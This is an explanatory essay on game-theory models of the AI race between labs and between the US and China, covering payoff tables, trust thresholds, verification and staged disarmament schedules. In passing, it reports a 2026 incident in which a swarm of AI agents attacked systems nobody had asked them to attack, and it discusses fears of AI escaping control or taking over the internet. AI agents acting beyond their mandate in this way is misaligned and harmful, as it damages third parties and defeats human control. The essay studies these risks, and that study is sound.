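# Disarmament Games: Whether Rival AI Developers Can Agree to Stop Racing, and How Each Could Check the Other

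## What an AI arms race is and what an agreement would have to do

In an arms race, each rival builds up a capability because the other does, although both might prefer that neither did. The best-known example is the build-up of nuclear missiles by the United States and the Soviet Union. In AI, the capability is the power of the models, and the rivals are companies as well as states. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to study whether these rivals could agree to stop, or at least slow down, and how each could check on the other. In one of its models, the disarmament game, players first take turns giving up strategies or resources, then compete with whatever they have left.

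The idea that enemies can bargain over weapons while remaining enemies became known as arms control around 1960. The most widely used definition comes from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) reprints alongside several forgotten alternatives. In their account, the relation between potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, reduce the expense and risk of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control is cooperation on those shared interests. It does not have to mean fewer weapons, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article in the journal Operations Research, acknowledges that by some measures the level of armament may not fall at all.

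Donald Brennan, another strategist of the period, set a stricter standard, that arms control should reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than its own measures add. The standard suits AI fairly well because an agreement can create new dangers. Inspectors can leak secrets, and a developer that honors a pause can fall behind one that cheats.

### The rivals and what they could limit

At the end of 2026, the most capable AI models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also competes with them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. The American and Chinese governments are rivals too. In September, when asked whether the industry should slow down, President Donald Trump answered that America was ahead of China and should stay ahead. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting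 global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Reuters for the remark. So there are two races, one between companies and one between countries, and an American company that slows down has to think about both.

The word "race" may describe the countries less well than the companies. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 Brookings podcast episode, discussed how differently the two governments approach AI. This matters for the definition above because a government that develops AI for reasons unrelated to its rival will not stop merely because its rival does.

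Several leaders of these companies say they want to go slower. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, and that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on a computer for long stretches without a person directing each step) attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Such a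 disaster would hit every developer, whoever caused it, so even a company that wants to win has some reason to want everyone to slow down.

An agreement also needs something to limit. Chips are an obvious candidate, since developers need many of them to train and run models. Proposals to limit chips have so far been mostly one-sided. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's head of public policy wants the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Developers could also limit training runs, the long computations that produce a model, by making them smaller or starting them later. Or they could slow releases, for instance by testing every model first. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks it would be harder to agree with adversaries on shared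 tests of this kind than on a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.

The newest candidate is research done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. If this trend continues far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily started with 14 days and postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario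 Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days so short that it is nearly worthless.

Outsiders can see some of these things far more easily than others. A large data centre is hard to hide, but the tasks a company gives its own model leave no evidence outside the company.

### How to read the payoff table

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose between holding back and racing. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The table shows both developers' scores for each of the four possible outcomes, with A's first.

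| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores C (3) if both hold back, R (1) if both race, T (5) if it races alone and the other does not respond, and S (0) if it holds back alone. The numbers are illustrative, but there are reasons for their order. A developer that races alone takes the lead and the market. If both race, their relative positions stay roughly the same and they share a greater danger. A developer that holds back alone loses ground and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

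If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. A game with this order of payoffs, T above C above R above S, is a prisoner's dilemma. The term appears in the title of a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

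The outcome in which both players race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If one player stops racing while the other continues, its payoff in the table falls from 1 to 0. The outcome in which both hold back is not an equilibrium, because a player that switches to racing raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome for everyone in it, and here both players would be better off if both held back, since each would get 3 instead of 1.

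A promise to hold back changes none of these numbers, but a commitment does, because the player removes one of its own options in advance or attaches a penalty to it. The effect depends heavily on the commitment's terms. If A binds itself to hold back whatever B does, B gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing, so B races and A gets 0. If A binds itself to hold back for as long as B does and to race otherwise, B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so B holds back. In June 2026, Anthropic's position on a full pause was conditional in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support one only if well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions".

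Penalties can have the same effect. Suppose both players accept a penalty of 3 points for racing. T falls from 5 to 2 and R from 1 to −2, so holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty applies only to a player that races while the other holds back, T falls to 2 but R stays at 1. Holding back is then the better choice only for a player that expects its rival to hold back too, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

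Both the conditional commitment and the penalty depend on A finding out what B did. This requires verification, which means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) asks how a developer could verify that its competitors are following good practice and not cutting corners for an advantage. It calls on developers to make claims precise enough for evidence to count for or against them, and warns that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

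In practice, each side will see only some of what the other does, or will see it with error or delay. This is called partial observability, and the same table shows its effect. Suppose A holds back, but if it catches B cheating, it starts racing early enough that both score 1. If A catches one secret breach in four, B can expect ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 5 = 4 from cheating and 3 from complying, so B cheats. If A catches three in four, B can expect ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 from cheating, so it does better to comply.

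False accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. If A wrongly accuses an honest B one time in four and starts racing, B's expected payoff from honesty is only ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2.25, barely more than the 2 it expects from cheating. These calculations depend on the sizes of the payoffs, whereas the equilibrium above depended only on their ranking.

Delay in detecting cheating is a particular problem in AI. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of task a model can reliably complete on its own was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a developer that cheats unnoticed for eight months could have a model that handles tasks four times as long.

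### Three obstacles that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that rivals can agree on AI often give several reasons at once. These reasons are worth separating because they call for different remedies.

Some players may not want to stop. In the table, both prefer mutual restraint (C) to a mutual race (R), but a player that expects to win the race might put R at 4. It would then lose by accepting restraint at 3, and inspection could not change that. There is a good deal of evidence for this attitude in Washington. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. In Part 2 of his essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and asks only for a slower pace.

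Beijing has its own reason to refuse, since a freeze preserves whatever lead exists on the day it begins. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed described the American debate as an attempt to contain China, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the US threaten to throttle China's progress, which would make the race less attractive to China than a deal. Amodei would instead ask for less, arguing, as ABC News reported, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could add a lot of safety. This is plausible for a company or country with a comfortable lead, but much less clear for one that is only a few months ahead.

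A second obstacle is distrust. Both sides may prefer mutual restraint, yet each may expect the other to race. McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. Such suspicion is correct in a prisoner's dilemma, because breaking the agreement still offers the payoff of 5 even when relations are friendlier. Wagman (2026) sensibly concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact should not depend on trust. It should set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side can be confident enough that the other is also constrained.

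That confidence runs into the third obstacle, which is technical. Two rivals could want to stop and be willing to bind themselves, yet have no way to prove that they had stopped. Altman said in September that a deal between the US and China would be "like a one-page document", a remark that *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) treats with some scorn. A page may be enough for the terms, but neither government could use it to check what was running in the other's data centres. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated pause in June, it said, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that labs must be able to verify that their rivals have stopped, and that nobody should be able to use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". The company used nuclear arms control as its comparison but, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else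 Does* noted, conceded that the comparison soon fails because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

One way to test a government's objection to an agreement is to ask whether it would still refuse to sign if inspection were perfect, free, and leaked no secrets. If so, it prefers the race or dislikes the terms, even if its officials cite verification as the obstacle.

### The questions for an agreement

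An analyst or a negotiator with a draft agreement in hand, whether between companies or between states, can put these questions to it:

1. Which game are the rivals playing? The table above is one possibility, and a remedy that works for one order of payoffs can fail for another.
2. In what order should they make their cuts, so that neither side is exposed along the way?
3. How much should each know about the other's progress?
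4. How often must they catch cheating for compliance to be the better choice?
5. What can inspectors actually measure in AI development: chips, electricity, training runs, or the work that models do inside a company?
6. What would a rival learn from those inspections that it could use to catch up or to attack?
7. How will the others answer a breach, and will they still have time when they discover it?

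## Working out which game the rivals are playing

Whether two rivals can agree to hold back depends first on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back (C), both race (R), it races alone (T) and it holds back alone (S). An analyst can find each rival's ranking by asking three questions. Would it rather that both held back or that both raced? If the other held back, would it hold back too? If the other raced, would it race too?

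| Game | Ranking | Result without an agreement | What an agreement must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | Both race | Make cheating earn less than C |
| Trust dilemma | C highest, S lowest | Both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects | Show each side that the other is holding back |
| Deadlock | T > R > C > S | Both race, and both prefer it | Offer different terms, since neither side wants these |
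| Harmony | C > T and S > R | Both hold back | Nothing |

If inspectors report that B is holding back, A's response depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, A will race, because its payoff from racing alone (T) is higher than its payoff when both hold back (C). The agreement therefore has to lower T below C, for instance with a penalty. In a trust dilemma, the report is enough to make A hold back too, because A would lose by racing.

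### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

Much of the dispute about AI races is about whether C or T is higher. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to a developer (C = 1). If it races alone, it gets W if its AI stays under control and nothing if there is a catastrophe, which has probability q. Racing alone is then worth (1 − q) × W on average (T), which is less than restraint once q exceeds 1 − 1/W. This threshold is 50% for a developer that values winning twice as much as restraint (W = 2), and 20% for one that values winning only slightly more (W = 1.25).

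This calculation assumes that a catastrophe would wipe out only the value of restraint, but many people think it would be far worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, instead compares what a developer would gain by winning with what it would lose in a catastrophe. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. It is 50% if the two are equal, 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That figure holds only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would be about as bad as winning would be good.

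Ash worried most about how terrible it would be to lose. In the post's model, how bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, because a player cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. It does affect how much trust the player needs.

Abraham and colleagues at RAND get a similar result for two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can replace people in most or all intellectual work. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and only one gets there first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first, but any acceleration by either country imposes the same cost on both. Suppose the first country gets 10 and the second gets 2, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The gain from accelerating alone is then a quarter of the difference between the prizes, or 2. The game is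 a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 1 and a trust dilemma if it is 4. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also for RAND, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

To change the game, the danger has to reach a developer that races alone. If accidents become likely only when two developers rush at once, R falls but T stays the same, and the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, for example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with C = 3, T = 4, R = 2 and S = 0. They argue that a race would raise the risk of war, misuse and loss of control, then lower R to 1, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

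### How much trust a trust dilemma needs

A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because each side may doubt that the other will hold back. Suppose C, T, R and S are 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the rival holds back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is more than 2/3.

The trust needed depends on two differences. C − T is what a player loses by racing when its rival holds back, which is 1 here. R − S is what it gains by racing when its rival also races, which is 2 here. The trust needed is R − S divided by the sum of the two differences, so it falls when racing alone becomes less attractive and rises when being left behind becomes worse.

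*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the best-known case that the race is a trust dilemma. It concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it accepts the two assumptions that advocates of racing rely on: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. It then argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to overwhelm every army would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control, and the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop controls. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage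 over their own country's institutions. A state that raced alone would face all three dangers, so the argument lowers T.

Katzke and Futerman's payoff table gives a lone racer 0 and a lone holdout 2, which does not fit the game they describe. They seem to have swapped the two numbers. Once corrected, the payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint (C), 2 for racing alone (T), 1 for mutual racing (R) and 0 for holding back alone (S). Holding back is then the better choice if the rival holds back with probability above 1/9, which is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them.

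They also claim that the trust needed falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but this is true only if the other payoffs stay fixed. A catastrophe that hits everyone lowers R and S together, so the difference between them does not shrink, and the whole effect comes from T. In the RAND example, the trust needed is the gain from accelerating (2) divided by the shared cost, so it is one half when the cost is 4 and one quarter when the cost is 8.

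In Katzke and Futerman's example of a rational race, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. So the United States builds. It would stop if inspectors could bring its estimate of China's chance below 10%.

### When the rival is already racing

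In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a coefficient for the strength of the rivalry. Work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) slows capability down, so a country that pauses for safety becomes less secure if the other continues. Each country therefore cuts alignment to the minimum. They justify the formula by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a more distant one.

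However, the formula contains no term for a catastrophe, so no level of danger could persuade a government in this model to stop. The model may fairly describe how some officials think, but it cannot show that they would still think this way if the danger became immediate.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) does count the catastrophe and still predicts a race. Both sides are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do it. A catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AI turns out safe 80% of the time, and the loser gets nothing. Leading is then better than following if the prize exceeds 1.25, whether a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 or 100 for each side. But deployment has a positive expected value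 only if the prize exceeds 6.25 when the loss is 20, or 26.25 when it is 100. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys at an expected loss because following would be even worse.

Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, but the two are compatible. In the RAND model too, the shared harm lowers R and S equally, and accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides wait, which is what an agreement would provide. The comparison is still a useful warning that telling a government how bad the catastrophe would be does not change its choice once it is convinced that its rival will not stop.

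Fear of a worse catastrophe may even strengthen the incentive to race. A developer that thinks its own AI would be safe 90% of the time, and its rival's only 80%, sees deploying first as a way to reduce the danger to everyone. If a catastrophe would do 20 units of harm, this adds 2 units to the value of going first, and if it would do 100, it adds 10. Tan calls this extra value a "saviour premium" and thinks that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified acceleration in this way.

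Tan's remedies fit a prisoner's dilemma because they change the payoff from racing. They include making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 20, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 44% of the prize.

In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, both earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that when AGI arrives, accelerating alone is worth 1 more than restraint. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as its interim returns are at least 0.11 higher per round than those from accelerating alone. The required difference rises to 1 if the chance is 50%, and to 9 if it is 90%. An agreement therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches.

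It is doubtful whether restraint earns more than accelerating alone even before AGI arrives, because the developer with the stronger model tends to win the customers. Abraham and colleagues show that the threat of punishment can still sustain restraint if both countries would respond to a breach by accelerating permanently, AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and both countries earn more before it arrives when both hold back than when both accelerate.

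### Four worlds and the effect of a lead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring most of these considerations into one model, in which two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. It has four variables:

- The capability gap is the distance between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
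- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence has a safe win, worth 1, as its unit. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty determines how strongly a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

A state that races moves faster but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts no such risk. The pause is temporary, and one of the two states eventually wins safely.

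The 15% is a judgment based on surveys. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The estimate from an older survey was 31% for a bad or extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often about 5%. These figures concern advanced AI in general, but the model requires the risk a state adds by racing when it could have paused, which the surveys did not measure.

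The four variables produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because they fear a catastrophe more than defeat. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, they face the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Their formulas show where the boundaries lie. For two equal states, with a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma, where greater harm reduces the trust needed to pause. A state must be 79% sure that its rival will pause if the harm is 2, but only 20% sure if it is 5.

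Above 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced, which could never happen in Tan's model. A state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning, and of winning safely, so its pause cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. In Tan's model, pausing while the rival races leaves the risk unchanged. Whether fear alone could stop a government therefore depends on whether its own restraint would make the world safer while the rival continued.

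Roussel and colleagues find that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly equal, because a little extra speed can then change who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier model of AI races gave a similar result. But a larger lead does not produce a joint pause. The table shows the formulas' results when the loss from a catastrophe is 2 and the other settings are unchanged.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Result |
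|---|---|
| 50% | Trust dilemma |
| 73% | Both race |
| 88% | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |

In the middle row, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 27% to 62% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but it expects the laggard to race, so it races too. With the larger lead in the bottom row, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, because a pause leaves it with a 12% chance of winning and nothing if it loses.

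An American lead over China would therefore make it easier for the United States to stop and harder for China. The obvious remedy is to give the loser something. If this cuts the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the middle row becomes a trust dilemma. For two equal states, the cost at which a joint pause becomes possible falls from 1.6 to about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect.

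The model has limits, most of which Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. It includes only two states, each state chooses only once, and the loser cannot go on to build a dangerous system of its own. More players would probably make a pause harder to achieve.

### Do leaders see the danger?

All these thresholds depend on what the people in charge believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed that November; and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States then set up. These are good evidence of concern but weaker evidence about payoffs, because a government can sign a declaration and still prefer winning to a joint pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the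 Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and has since called for a ban on superintelligence.

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, among the heads of the companies, Amodei and Musk have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Hassabis "probably non-negligible". The post concludes that, on their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. At 10%, this follows only if a leader considers a catastrophe at least nine times as bad as winning is good. The post regards that as a conservative assumption, and for humanity as a whole it probably is. But one reader replied that winning could let an individual leader escape ageing and death, which makes the prize much larger. The decision also depends on the risk a leader sees in racing alone, rather than on the general risk of catastrophe, and leaders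 who believe their own company is the careful one will put that risk lower.

Tan predicts that even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 partly tested this prediction. It helped prompt the September calls for a slowdown, so beliefs can evidently shift, but behaviour has changed much less, as Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step.

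### Is winning decisive?

The case for racing also assumes that the prize is large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. The advantage may depend on the size of the lead. If the leader's AI were at level 30 on some scale of capability and everyone else's were at level 15, the leader might overpower them, but it could not if theirs were at level 29. Large leads are hard to keep, since followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's model or steal the model itself. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 would stop the best-equipped states. A country that feared defeat could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

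The strongest reply is that self-improving AI could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control. That is plausible, but it reduces the chance of domination without ruling it out, and they say that none of their points is conclusive.

They use these arguments to lower T from 4 to 3, which makes C, T, R and S equal to 3, 3, 1 and 0, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still weakly dominant. A player does equally well by racing or holding back if the rival holds back, and better by racing if the rival races, so any doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to make the player race. The argument works only if T falls a little below 3. Their other point, that racing makes the rival more likely to race, strengthens the case for holding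 back, because the table treats the rival's choice as fixed and so omits this effect. They supported that point by arguing in July 2025 that there was no real race to AGI yet, which is harder to maintain at the end of 2026.

Their argument also fits poorly with Katzke and Futerman's. If the advantage is decisive, racing risks attack and loss of control. If it is not, there is less to win but also less reason to start a war. Neither paper deals with the difficult cases in between, where a lead brings large profits or a useful military edge but no one expects it to bring domination. This is the kind of race companies ordinarily face, and it looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma.

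### When the two sides rank the outcomes differently

Most of these models give both players the same payoffs. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and unequal payoffs as limitations of their own model. They note that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading them through its economy. A country that can do well as a follower gains less by being first. China could then be in a trust dilemma while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma. The positions could be reversed if the United States came to fear a catastrophe more.

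Suppose A's payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 0, as in the example above, while B's are the 3, 5, 1 and 0 of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does. A would have liked to hold back, but it knows B will race, so it races too. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though A has no wish to cheat. Better evidence about B would only confirm A's fears. The agreement has to change what B earns by cheating, and A then has to be convinced that this has changed.

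Often A will not know which kind of rival it faces. It can hold back only if it sees at least a 2/3 chance that B will do the same, so even a modest suspicion that B is in a prisoner's dilemma is enough to start a race. B has every reason to say that it wants only reassurance, whether or not this is true. Negotiators who cannot tell which game B is playing would do better to draft the agreement for a prisoner's dilemma, because a penalty that deters a rival tempted to cheat does no harm to one that is not. This approach requires more demanding inspection, since a penalty deters only if cheating is likely to be detected.

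## Ordering the cuts so that neither side is left exposed

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides may want mutual restraint and still refuse to go first. Countries usually deal with this by disarming in stages, so that neither is ever too exposed if the other stops. In *Disarmament Games*, the computer scientists Deng and Conitzer (2017) modeled this practice mathematically and asked which outcomes rivals can reach through it.

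The disarmament game has two stages. In the first, the players alternate, and on each turn a player either permanently removes some of its own options or removes nothing. Both players see every removal. The second stage begins as soon as one player removes nothing. Both players then choose simultaneously from their remaining options, and the game ends.

### An example with a weapon in reserve

In the main example, each player can hold back, race, or use a third option, bad for both sides, that Deng and Conitzer call Painful. A's payoff is listed first.

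| | B holds back | B races | B uses Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **A uses Painful** | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so without disarmament both race and get 1.

Suppose A gives up racing. B would still rather race, and A's best reply is Painful, which gives it 0.5 rather than the 0 it would get by holding back. If the cuts stopped here, each player would get 0.5. B can do better by giving up racing too, because holding back is then the best choice for both, and each gets 3.

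A player's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. A schedule like this can work only if, at every turn, the security level of the player about to move is no higher than that player's payoff at the end of the schedule. The example easily meets this condition.

| Position | Next to move | Its security level | Its payoff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has given up anything | A | 0.5 | 3 |
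| A has given up racing | B | 0.5 | 3 |
| Both have given up racing | A | 0.1 | 3 |

If the mover's security level were higher than its final payoff, it would stop the process and take the guaranteed amount. If the security level is never higher, the other player can deter any departure from the schedule by ending the first stage at once and choosing whatever holds the offender to its security level. An offender cannot do better by removing something other than what the schedule requires, because that leaves it with fewer options. Deng and Conitzer prove that a schedule is part of a Nash equilibrium if and only if it passes this test.

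The example works because A keeps Painful until B has given up racing. If A had given up both options on its first turn, B could have guaranteed itself 4 by racing, since A could only hold back. For AI, the nearest equivalent to Painful might be a government's power to cut off its rival's chip supply, which would also hurt its own chipmakers.

An ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no such option. Once A gives up racing, B's security level rises from R to T, here from 1 to 4. B would get only 3 by following A, so the schedule fails at the second turn. A trust dilemma passes the test because T is below C, and one side's cut is enough to bring about mutual restraint. A deadlock fails the test before anyone makes a cut, since each player can already guarantee itself R and prefers that to C.

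### Cutting a little at a time

Partial cuts can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player lowers the maximum probability with which it may race, without giving up the option entirely. Deng and Conitzer suggest that the number could also be the share of a player's resources that it devotes to some activity. For AI, that might be the share of a developer's chips that it may use to train more powerful models.

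Suppose C, T, R and S are 3, 4, 1 and 0. If a player's own limit is p, its rival's is q, and both race as much as their limits allow, the player gets 3 + p − 3q. Lowering its own limit therefore raises its rival's payoff by three times as much as it reduces its own.

Neither player will make any cuts if both know which cut will be the last. The player due to make the last cut gains by keeping what it has, so it refuses. The cut before that then becomes the last, and its maker refuses too, and so on back to the first. Deng and Conitzer solve this by having the players toss a weighted coin after every cut. With probability δ, the process ends and the players compete with what they have left. Otherwise they continue, so neither ever knows that its next cut will be the last.

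Each cut multiplies the mover's limit by a factor k < 1. Suppose both limits stand at x and it is A's turn. A loses (1 − k)x by cutting. With probability 1 − δ the process continues and B makes a cut of the same size, which is worth 3(1 − k)x to A. So A is willing to cut if 3(1 − δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if δ is at most 2/3. B's position is slightly worse because A's next cut will be only k times as large as B's. B is willing to cut if 3k(1 − δ) is at least 1, so k must be at least 1/(3(1 − δ)).

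For example, if the coin has a 10% chance of ending the process after each cut, k must be at least 0.37. The table shows what happens when each side halves its limit every time.

| | A's limit | B's limit | A's payoff if the process ends here | B's payoff if the process ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| A cuts | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B cuts | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2 |
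| A cuts | 25% | 50% | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| B cuts | 25% | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At its first turn, B would get 2.5 by stopping, but it expects 2.79 from continuing. If A had instead cut its limit to 30%, B would have got 3.1 by stopping, more than the 2.92 it would expect from continuing at that pace. A first cut that is too large therefore gives the rival a reason to stop.

In real negotiations, δ could stand for the chance that an election or a war ends the process at any step. The higher this chance, the smaller the cuts have to be. If it is 50%, neither side can cut its limit by more than a third at a time.

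A is somewhat exposed at the start, since its payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 if the coin ends the process after its first cut. Cutting by a tenth each time would reduce that fall to 0.1. But each side would then need 29 cuts instead of five to bring both limits below 5%. If every cut took a month to carry out and check, the process would take nearly five years instead of ten months, which is a long delay for rivals in a fast-moving field. Smaller cuts can also leave A worse off overall, because with a 10% chance of ending after each cut, A's expected payoff would be only 1.63, compared with 2.43 from halving.

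### Which outcomes rivals can reach

Under the "folk theorems" for repeated games, roughly, players who meet often enough and care enough about the future can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than its security level. Deng and Conitzer prove a similar theorem for partial disarmament, although the players compete only once. For any pair of payoffs that the original game can produce on average and that gives both players more than their security levels, some schedule of partial cuts leads to an equilibrium in which both get at least that much. The theorem strictly requires an endless series of cuts, but the coin comes as close to this as one likes when δ is small. A fixed number of steps also comes close, because a player gains little by skipping a tiny last cut (0.03 after five halvings by each side).

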